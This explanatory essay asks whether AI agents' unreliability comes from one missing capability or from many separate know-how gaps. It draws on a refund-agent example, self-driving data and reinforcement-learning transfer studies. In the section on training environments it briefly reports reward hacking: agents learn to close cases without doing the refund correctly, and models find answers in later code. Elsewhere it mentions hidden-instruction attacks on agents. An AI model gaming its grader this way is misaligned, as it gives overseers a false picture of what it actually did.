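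Suppose a refund agent misreads sarcasm and also pays twice when the payment tool times out. Its inability to learn from these mistakes explains why it still makes them a month later, but not why it made them in the first place. The fact that AI systems share this limitation is therefore weak evidence that their failures share a cause.

The case that AI failures share a remedy is stronger than the case that they share a cause. Clerks' mistakes also have many causes, including ignorance, haste and confusing forms, but practice reduces most of them without anyone having to list them first. An AI agent that could improve with practice in the same way might not need a separate fix for each fault. But researchers disagree about what that ability consists of.

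### Learning from feedback on the job

Patel's own candidate for the missing capability is learning from feedback. If the agent learned this way, a supervisor would have to correct it about gift cards only once. It could also pick up unwritten habits, such as being lenient with regular customers. But it would still get some unfamiliar cases wrong the first time, and it might still occasionally make mistakes on refunds it already knows how to do.

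Patel doesn't expect scaling to supply this ability. He sees no obvious way to add continuous learning to current models, and he thinks more data alone would change office work little. If progress had stopped in mid-2025, he would expect less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person can. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he agreed with most of the essay but would give even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research.

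### Recovering from failure

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, left the company to work on what happens when a model gets stuck. He says models lack a good way to update their beliefs and knowledge after a failure (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*). A person who gets stuck tries something else, learns from the result and usually finds a way through. Tworek also calls training fragile, while human learning stabilises itself. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of the same podcast interview, adds that training can "explode" without constant effort to keep it on track. A system that kept learning while in use would need to be much more robust, since nobody would be watching each update.

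For the refund agent, this ability would help when something visibly goes wrong. If the order system rejected a request, the agent would work out why and try another route instead of just repeating it. The ability would do little about silent failures, such as refunding the wrong customer, because the payment goes through and the agent sees no error to recover from.

According to Stellar Moments, Tworek thinks scaling reliably improves whatever developers train a model to do, but models probably don't do very well outside their training. More reinforcement learning might eventually fix this, but he leans towards thinking something new is necessary.

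### Generalising from few examples

Sutskever thinks models fail because they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more.

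Sutskever thinks part of the difference may lie in what reinforcement learning calls a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game, and a learner driver can tell immediately that they are driving badly. The simplest form of reinforcement learning scores only the finished attempt, even after thousands of steps. But Sutskever doesn't regard the value function as the missing insight. He says that anything it makes possible can also be done without it, only more slowly.

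A refund agent that generalised well could combine its rules for gift cards and bundles to handle a bundle bought with a gift card. It would also be less likely to change its decision because a customer worded a request differently, a weakness the Princeton team found. But generalising doesn't help with facts nobody has given the agent. If the shop stopped accepting returns of headphones last week, the agent can't infer this from its other rules.

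Sutskever told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He believes that a machine learning principle underlies human generalisation and that researchers can find it, but he won't describe his ideas about it publicly. One possible obstacle, he says, is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

### Noticing and correcting mistakes

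People may instead get through long tasks partly because they are good at catching their errors, even if they aren't especially accurate. Someone who types the wrong amount often notices before submitting it. A lack of this ability fits the random failures that remained in the Princeton data better than a lack of know-how does.

Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 99% of the time, notices 90% of its mistakes, and fixes all the ones it notices. Its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% to about 90%. This assumes that it never mistakenly changes a correct step. An agent that checked its work this well could catch the wrong order number or the second payment. It would not catch a violation of a rule it had never seen, because its work would look correct when checked against the wrong policy.

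The ability is also necessary for learning. Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting. He identifies two weaknesses that make this work less well for AI. First, AI struggles to judge its own work reliably when training rewards it for favorable judgments. As a result, the agent might learn to write refund notes that look correct instead of paying the right amount. Second, AI has low sample efficiency, meaning it learns too little from each example.

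Researchers differ on whether scaling will help. Some consider reliability the one major obstacle that standard scaling has basically never removed, but hope that training models to judge their own confidence or to delete errors as they write will help. Greenblatt regards both weaknesses as matters of degree and says AI systems are improving on them. He expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with many training environments, a lot of computation and far more data than a person ever sees. On that view, reliability would come from continued effort rather than one discovery.

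### A different learning algorithm

A more radical view is that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that no amount of data, reinforcement learning or surrounding software will change this. Its supporters point to the human cortex, which they describe as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out nearly random. The cortex's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people have used the same design to learn farming, science and rocket engineering. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot in a few hours with no change to that design. On this view, developers are using enormous amounts of computation and engineering to work around the lack of a fairly simple core of intelligence.

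An agent with this kind of algorithm would learn to handle refunds as a clerk does, so in principle it would overcome almost all the failures in the example, leaving only those that experienced clerks still make. But this is partly true by definition, because anyone who imagines a machine that learns as well as a person can blame every shortfall from human performance on the lack of that ability, whatever the actual cause.

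Critics also doubt that a simple core would mean a single breakthrough. The central ideas behind language models fit into a short guide, but turning them into today's systems took years of research. Evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations. Still, one of those innovations could account for most of the benefit.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also wants a different method. According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, he suggests that language models, despite their scale, may lose out to systems that learn from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is too complex for any system to learn it once and for all. Even at the refund desk, products, policies and methods of fraud keep changing.

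### Predicting the consequences of actions

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing capability is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action, so that it can compare plans before acting. He said in a talk that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, 2026). In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun says that giving an agent this ability is the only way to make it reliable.

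鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Chinese-language report of an interview with LeCun, describes a question that many language models get wrong. Asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, they recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun says that such models can describe consequences by repeating patterns from their training text, but don't simulate what would happen. He thinks document retrieval, tools and self-reflection are external additions that don't fix this flaw.

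His proposed design predicts an abstract description of the future and ignores unpredictable detail. Someone who pushes a full, open bottle knows that it may fall over, but can't predict which way it will fall or how the light will reflect off it. In March 2026, a small model of this type succeeded in 96% of attempts at simulated control tasks such as pushing a block into place. This result falls far short of showing that the approach can run a business process.

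A world model might stop the refund agent from paying twice, because the agent would predict that a second request could send a second payment. It wouldn't supply the shop's unwritten rules or detect a customer's sarcasm. LeCun would leave language, programming, mathematics and paperwork largely to language models and use world models for physical prediction and planning. Refunds are mostly paperwork, so his diagnosis applies less well to them than to robots. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he again told a Seoul audience that current systems do well on predictable tasks such as coding and mathematics.

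Yann LeCun thinks the next breakthrough won't come from ever-larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He has predicted that everyone will see the need for a new approach by early 2027, though he doesn't expect a solution by then.

### Are these one capability under several names?

Some of the candidates fit together as steps in learning from a mistake. The refund agent has to notice the mistake (Greenblatt's self-verification), work out what to do differently (Tworek's updating), apply the lesson to similar cases (Sutskever's generalisation) and keep it (Patel's continual learning).

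Each of these abilities is of limited use without the others. An agent that kept every correction but couldn't generalise would build up thousands of narrow rules, much like the patches its operator writes now. If it generalised well but kept nothing, someone would have to teach it again every day. And if it couldn't recognise its mistakes, it might treat every refund that drew no complaint as correct, and so overpay more consistently.

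The advocates also agree with parts of one another's diagnoses. Sutskever says that people rely on continual learning because they lack a huge amount of knowledge, and he imagines a future AI as an eager 15-year-old who still has to learn a profession. Tworek thinks general intelligence requires continual learning. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun counts long-term memory and learning from new experience among the things language models lack.

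But the parts of such a capability can be developed separately. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* treats generalisation as a separate problem, and gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. A company could also improve an agent's memory without making it better at spotting errors. Mowshowitz says that a fix feels one trick away, but adds that it might be ten tricks working together. If the ten work only in combination, outsiders could see them as a single advance, even though researchers had to solve ten problems.

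### Does it matter that the advocates disagree?

Many prominent researchers say AI is missing something fundamental, but they disagree about what it is. If a single gap explained most failures, one might expect them to agree. Several of them also have a stake in their answers, since Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton have each founded companies around their own approach. They could still be right, but their agreement that something is missing is weaker evidence because of it.

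Defenders of the single-capability view can reply that people often recognise a problem before they know its cause. Physicians identified scurvy as a single disease, and could treat it with citrus fruit, long before anyone discovered vitamin C. But physicians also once regarded fever as a disease, and it turned out to be a symptom of many different ones. So even if people agree that models don't learn as humans do, that difference could have one cause or several.

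There is some precedent for a sudden solution. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said of Patel's essay that this kind of limitation tends to hold until someone discovers a "magic trick", such as using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. That method solved several problems at once, but it didn't make agents reliable in general. Another such discovery might do more, or it might again solve only some of the problems.

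According to Stellar Moments, Tworek says he doesn't know which of two possible futures we are in. In one, a research breakthrough improves a model in every domain at once, while in the other, progress comes from data and each company specialises in the skills it trains for. He calls the current practice of adding data aimed at the previous model's weaknesses slow but very powerful.

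## Why might failures come from many separate gaps?

Supporters of the long-tail view usually blame gaps in know-how on the material that models learn from. People write down facts and results more often than the steps that led to them. A support ticket ends with "refund issued" and leaves out the screens the clerk checked, the wrong order she opened, and how she noticed the mistake. Published text leaves out even more, because writers remove their false starts. If this is right, a model trained mostly on text will know a lot about almost every job but lack practical know-how in all of them.

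### Procedural gaps at the refund desk

The shop's policy is to refund the card the customer paid with, but one customer's card has expired. The bank will usually transfer the money to the replacement card. If the customer has closed the account, though, the refund may come back several days later, so an experienced clerk makes a note to check. The agent might explain all this correctly if asked, but still close the case as soon as it sends the refund.

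Another customer ordered a lamp and a rug, which the warehouse sent separately. The order page changes to "delivered" when the first parcel arrives. The customer asked for a refund because the rug never came, but the agent saw "delivered" and refused. Clerks at this shop know the page is wrong about split shipments, so they look up each parcel with the courier.

A regular customer returns a birthday present two days after the 30-day limit. The written policy is to refuse, but the staff accept gifts up to a week late because a manager told them to at a meeting last year, and nobody wrote it down.

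Scaling would help with some of these gaps more than others. A larger model trained on more text might handle the expired card, because someone has probably explained online what happens to refunds on closed accounts. The fault in the order page exists only at this shop, although an agent could discover it by comparing the page with the courier's records. The manager's instruction isn't in any public text, so training on more public text would not supply it.

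This explanation is plausible but easy to overstate. Manuals, repair forums and the revision histories of computer programs are full of steps, mistakes and corrections. A sensible newcomer could also work out what to do about the expired card without having seen one before, so a gap in the training text doesn't have to cause a failure. Missing know-how is a poor explanation for the random failures in the Princeton tests.

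### How long is the tail?

The amount of repair work depends on how often each procedure comes up. Suppose customer service across all kinds of shops consists of 100,000 procedures, and the frequency of each is proportional to one over its rank, so the most common procedure comes up twice as often as the second. The n most common procedures then cover H(n)/H(100,000) of all cases, where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln(n) + 0.577. Since H(1,000) is about 7.49 and H(100,000) is about 12.09, an agent that has mastered the 1,000 most common procedures can handle about 62% of cases.

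After that, progress is slow. The agent needs about 30,000 procedures to cover 90% of cases and about 89,000 to cover 99%. The 50,000th procedure comes up about once in 600,000 cases, so a shop with 1,000 cases a month would see it about once in 50 years. Yet together, the procedures after the first 1,000 make up 38% of the work.

These numbers apply if developers fix one procedure at a time. But the expired card is similar to other problems, such as closed accounts, stolen cards and banks that have merged, and one lesson (check later whether the money arrived) covers all of them. The table shows how much shared lessons like this matter.

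| Assumption | Fixes for 90% of cases | Fixes for 99% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fix per procedure | 30,000 | 89,000 |
| One fix per family of 100 procedures with similar frequencies | 300 | 890 |
| One fix per family of 100, with common and rare procedures mixed evenly | 780 | 980 |
| One fix per procedure, but frequency falls as one over rank squared | 6 | 61 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the assumption that a procedure's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. That assumption is convenient and roughly fits the frequency of words in text, but it isn't a measurement of office work. If frequencies fall more steeply, the tail hardly matters. The calculation therefore can't establish that the tail is long. To find out, someone would have to measure how steeply the frequencies fall and how many procedures one fix covers.

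### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

Self-driving is the main precedent for working through a long tail of rare situations. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* lists hazards that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to deal with, including falling trees, unsupervised toddlers and a barbecue grill in the road. Waymo's dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recordings of situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving.

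Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was already driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo gave him a ride around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect. He thought a product was close, but he still doesn't consider self-driving finished, because it hasn't replaced human driving at scale.

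Karpathy calls getting from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He says the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, or roughly one every 20 to 30 months.

Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is less demanding than the refund arithmetic, in which the second nine takes about twice as many fixes as the first. For his rule to hold, each month of work has to remove the same fraction of the remaining failures, even as they become rarer and harder to find. That could happen if a growing fleet collected rare cases faster, or if later fixes covered larger groups of failures. But this is a rule of thumb, and Karpathy isn't sure how many nines Tesla achieved.

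He expects useful office agents to take about a decade for similar reasons. He says they need continual learning, but also general intelligence, the ability to operate a computer, and better handling of media other than text.

### How far has Waymo got?

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo says they drive over 4 million miles a week. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These reductions equal about 1.3 and 0.75 nines, respectively.

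The figures imply three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be luck. But the comparison covers only certain kinds of driving, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, was less favourable. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin.

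The cars can also stop and get help from remote staff, for example when they can't determine which lane to take. Karpathy suspects that people are more involved than passengers realise, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. A refund agent could similarly pass unfamiliar cases to a clerk. If the agent could detect when it needed help, this would turn many of its failures into delays, but the gaps that caused them would remain.

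### Do driving models improve with scale?

If every remaining failure needed its own repair, enlarging a driving model would improve it little. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to predict how the car and the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it would move.

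The team then adapted models of different sizes to drive in simulation. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or progressed much more or much less along its route than a human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training computation increased, although nobody had designed a fix for any particular situation.

The best-fitting curve had the form aC^b + K, where C is computation, b is negative and K is a constant. If K is real, more computation alone won't remove this floor. The researchers suspect that K comes mainly from their limited dataset, overlapping training examples and a simplified description of each scene. They caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish the curve.

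In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models to turn camera images directly into a driving path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving data. They estimated that, starting from the largest training set, reducing the error in the predicted end position by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. A larger model matched the smaller one's best result with 63% less data, so model size also limited performance.

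In simulated driving on two highway scenarios, however, the distance between failures stopped improving at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Enlarging the part of the model that plans the path didn't help. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of recoveries in the recordings. Competent drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so a model trained to imitate them gets few examples of how to get back. As with the refund desk, the training material shows work going well and contains few recoveries. One remedy the researchers suggest is to generate recoveries and add them to the training data.

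Data aimed at one weakness can reduce error with far fewer new examples than general data would need. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted driving into 23 types of situation. For one of the types the system handled worst, merging from a side road onto a main road, they raised the number of examples from 643 to 1,485 while keeping the total amount of data the same. The error in the planned path fell by 17%. Based on the study's curve for average error, a similar reduction from adding data of all kinds would take about 2.7 times as much data. This experiment used two million examples, so that would mean more than three million new ones instead of 842. The comparison is rough, because average error may not respond to more data in the same way as error in one kind of merge.

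But the same researchers found that a model can handle situations it never trained on. They removed two types of situation from the training data and tested the model on them. It did poorly after training on 50,000 examples of other driving. After two million, it did nearly as well as on similar situations from its training, and it did even better at steering around obstacles on a highway. The researchers think it combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed. These tests compared the model's planned path with a human driver's, and matching that path is easier than driving safely. In simulated drives, safety scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly as the training data grew.

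Developers can also automate some of the targeting. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each category of driving data improves a model's score and keep adding data from whichever category helps most. Their method beat the alternatives with up to 80% less data. Developers still have to define the categories and collect the recordings, but they don't have to diagnose each failure by hand.

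### Did special handling or general models solve the rare cases?

Waymo describes a system that mixes shared and specialised parts. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts one foundation model, a large model that serves many purposes, at the centre of that system. Waymo (2026) explains that models trained on images and language are good at high-level reasoning but lack spatial awareness and are too slow to control a car. It therefore uses them for deliberate reasoning and uses a faster component, which combines data from several sensors, for immediate control.

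Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment takes more than better AI. He thinks it is risky that competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since a shortcut would let newer companies catch up with its 15 years of work. Karpathy, who used to work for Tesla, thinks Tesla's approach will scale better.

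The crash figures don't separate the effect of a better model from that of extra sensors, detailed maps or remote staff, so they can't settle the argument. They do suggest that Waymo doesn't start from nothing in each new city. In Atlanta, where it has driven only 8.6 million miles, it had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, compared with 71% fewer in Phoenix, where it has driven 92 million. But Waymo chooses when to launch, and the figures don't measure how much work it did in Atlanta beforehand.

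### How far does driving resemble office work?

Many office mistakes are cheap and reversible. Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop $40 on average and a human check costs $2. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 unchecked refunds would lose the shop about $400, while checking them all would cost $2,000. Skipping the checks would save money at any accuracy above 95%. The shop could therefore put the agent to work after one or two nines of reliability and learn from its failures on the job. A robotaxi company couldn't accept a crash on one trip in a hundred, so it has to find most failures with a safety driver on board or in simulation.

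Karpathy accepts that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical, but he thinks its mistakes can still be serious. A coding error could leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. Even at the refund desk, fraudsters who discovered one gap in the agent's know-how could exploit it thousands of times. Office work is also much broader than driving, which Karpathy calls just one of thousands of things that people do.

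Patel also argues that self-driving teams spent years building basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have to some degree. Moving an agent into a new kind of office work might therefore be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy isn't sure how much of this groundwork language models already provide, because they still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

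### Does reliability have to come from use?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. He thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, so he doesn't expect programmers to write code for every one forever. But he thinks much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. That takes time, and people may not want an unfinished system to practise on them.

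In one of Narayanan's examples, he plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he always wins. When he asks why he is so good, it gives absurd answers, such as that he must be skilled at "reading robot minds". The model fails to account for the fact that players normally move at the same time, while in a chat they take turns. This behaviour changed sharply between versions of GPT-4, which Narayanan attributes to training aimed at this kind of awareness, but GPT-4o then did worse. If he is right about the cause, developers closed a small procedural gap with a narrow fix that didn't last.

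Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that companies must go through every domain this way. She thinks models may still be below human level in one or two abilities, perhaps noticing and correcting their own errors and learning without huge amounts of data, and that reliability might follow once these catch up. Companies could develop these abilities in games, programming and other areas where models can practice easily. After ten million rounds of video games, for example, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Models could then become reliable in many jobs at about the same time.

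Narayanan agrees that the gap between capability and reliability doesn't logically have to take long to close, but he thinks it probably will. He remembers people expecting useful agents within a week of GPT-4's release because they saw only a capability problem. He says they then ran into poor reliability, high costs, trouble with context, and attacks that hide instructions in text the agent reads.

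To separate slow progress from high cost, Cotra suggested having a small team build an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding by checking everything three times, even if too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", but he had seen no sign that more computation alone could achieve it at the time. He would also change his mind if, within a year or two, a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights worked well straight away.

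Cotra places the possibilities on a scale, from one brilliant algorithm invented in a basement to billions of data points for each job. In 2025 she thought AI was at neither end but could plausibly end up close to the single algorithm. She would prefer the data-heavy end for safety, because harms would appear in small forms first, leaving time to respond. She and Narayanan agree that the evidence to look for is whether skills from games and simulations carry over to messy real work.

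## Does a fix in one area carry over to others?

Suppose developers teach the refund agent to check parcels with the courier because the shop's order page is wrong about split shipments. The agent might learn only to make that check, or it might learn to distrust any record that a second source contradicts, which would also prevent mistakes with invoices and stock counts. Improvement on tasks that a fix did not target is called transfer.

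How much each fix carries over to other faults can matter more than how many separate causes there are. Removing 90 of 100 separate faults takes 90 repairs if nothing carries over, but only 28 if each repair also removes 5% of the remaining faults. If nothing carries over and every second repair introduces a new fault, it takes 180. With enough carryover, many small improvements have nearly the same effect as one general improvement, and the two views lead to similar predictions.

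### How developers train a skill

Developers now add many skills through reinforcement learning in training environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the setting that determines what those actions do. For the refund agent, that might be a copy of the shop's order system and a courier's tracking page. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another language model. Training then works like this:

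1. The model receives a task, such as a customer's request for a refund on a missing rug.
2. It attempts the task several times.
3. The grader scores each attempt, for example 1 if the right customer gets the right amount and 0 otherwise.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

A common version of the last step subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts in eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task, so developers want tasks that are hard but possible. Several interviewees asked for a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start, and one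 suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

This makes the method less suited to raising reliability beyond 99%. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time will pass all eight attempts 92% of the time, and it learns nothing from those groups. Dropping tasks at a 70% success rate saves computation but ends training on them before the model is consistent. That may be one reason accuracy rose much faster than consistency in the Princeton tests.

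A flawed grader can also train an agent to do the wrong thing. If the refund grader only checked whether the agent had closed the case, the agent would learn to close cases whether or not it had handled the refund correctly. Interviewees called this problem, known as reward hacking, a top concern. In programming tasks, some models have found the answer in later versions of the code.

### How many environments are there, and what do they cost?

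More than 35 companies sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the AI industry. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. The market is largely private, so nobody outside it knows the total number.

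The first training tasks were in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. The use of office tasks, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records, is now growing quickly. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that what a model learns from them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the computing cost of training on a task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected that a model would soon produce about 500,000 tokens per attempt and make 64 attempts at each task. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if developers use the task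 in five training runs. They conclude that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a good task rather than waste computation on a cheap one. All three work for Mechanize, which sells environments, so they benefit if developers agree.

### Does the need for environments show that something is missing?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel treats this spending as evidence that models lack a general ability to learn. He argues that if models will soon be able to learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them Excel and web browsing beforehand, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

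Patel's main example, in the full text that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the model would work only for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist's next small task would need another round of training. If a skill takes 100 training tasks at $1,000 each, the $100,000 total is worth spending on something that every office does, but is far too much for one laboratory's slides.

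One objection is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having the model learn it again at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Others reply that developers only need to automate AI research, after which millions of automated researchers could work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also argues that an automated AI researcher wouldn't need to be good at PowerPoint, so developers who teach models to use PowerPoint must expect them to keep generalising poorly.

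The spending suggests that developers don't expect their next models to pick up these skills on their own. But a company that expected a general learner in three years would still buy environments to improve the product it sells this year. Patel's choice between two futures also leaves out a third, in which a model becomes a general learner by practising enough different skills.

### Could enough environments produce general skill?

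Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued for this third possibility in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, six months before Patel's essay. Before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, developers trained a model on general text and then adjusted it separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, and it often beat models that had been adjusted for those tasks. Barnett and his coauthors think reinforcement learning is still at the pre-GPT-3 stage. They agree that the skills it produces today break down outside the situations the model trained on, but they expect training across thousands of varied environments to change that.

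The amount of practice required is very large. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. Using as much computation for reinforcement learning as the largest models use for pre-training would require roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks. One proposal for supplying them is to have models copy existing software from a detailed specification, so that a grader can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. A long copying task would also reward a model for noticing and correcting its own mistakes.

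The comparison with text is weak, as the authors partly acknowledge, because the text for GPT-3 already existed, while somebody has to build environments and make sure the graders work. Existing software helps with programming, but there is no similar archive of customer refund tasks with reliable scoring. The authors also doubt that copying software would lead to the full automation of work, since a model could become an excellent programmer and still be a poor manager.

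Patel also writes that pre-training improved models along a regular, well-documented curve, but that no one has published a comparable curve for reinforcement learning. He cites Ord's estimate that computation for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to produce a gain similar to the one between successive GPT generations.

### What happens when researchers train only one skill?

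Experiments that measure transfer directly have so far produced conflicting results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers, and another with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

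In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B as an agent in one simulated setting at a time, then tested it in others. The settings included an online shop, a household, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The table gives success rates before and after training.

| Training | Trained skill | Other skills |
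| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, reinforcement learning | Competition problems: 13.0% to 55.7% | Science questions: 42.6% to 57.7%; programming: 29.7% to 40.6%; following instructions: 69.2% to 70.0% |
| Mathematics, imitation | Competition problems: 13.0% to 52.0% | Science questions: 42.6% to 55.9%; programming: 29.7% to 21.9%; following instructions: 69.2% to 42.3% |
| Online shop, reinforcement learning | Shopping: 34.4% to 58.0% | Household: 25.8% to 10.8%; Sokoban: 12.5% to 12.8% |
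| Sokoban, reinforcement learning | Sokoban: 12.5% to 48.5% | Household: 25.8% to 20.5%; shopping: 34.4% to 15.0% |

Teaching the model mathematics by reinforcement learning or by imitation improved its mathematics by almost the same amount, but the two methods affected its other skills very differently. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved other skills. Some of the gains may also have come from starting with a model fresh from pre-training, since the training may have taught it to reason before answering, or to give answers in the expected form, as well as mathematics.

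Reinforcement learning did not protect the agents in the same way. Training in the online shop more than halved their success rate on household tasks. Training on Sokoban puzzles preserved other skills better than training in the more realistic household, so realism didn't explain which training did the most damage. Liu and colleagues think the damage depends more on how much information the agent has to read at each step and how far ahead it has to plan.

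Researchers tested adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of an agent's training attempts on shop tasks. The agent then solved 17.8% of household tasks, compared with 10.8% after shop training without those details, but it had solved 25.8% before any shop training. Letting the agent reason step by step also helped preserve its other skills. The researchers call their evidence from four settings indicative rather than conclusive.

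In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models' accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas developers had trained them on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Twelve models got worse outside their training areas and six got better. Eight got worse even within their training areas.

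Because those models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment. It trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Training on mathematics also improved programming, but training on mathematics or programming did not help with law, finance or medicine. The third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the subjects it trained on. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming share a strict, step-by-step style of reasoning, while the other subjects have little in common even with one another. One of the public models fell from 64% to 48% at checking statements against tables after its developers trained it on finance.

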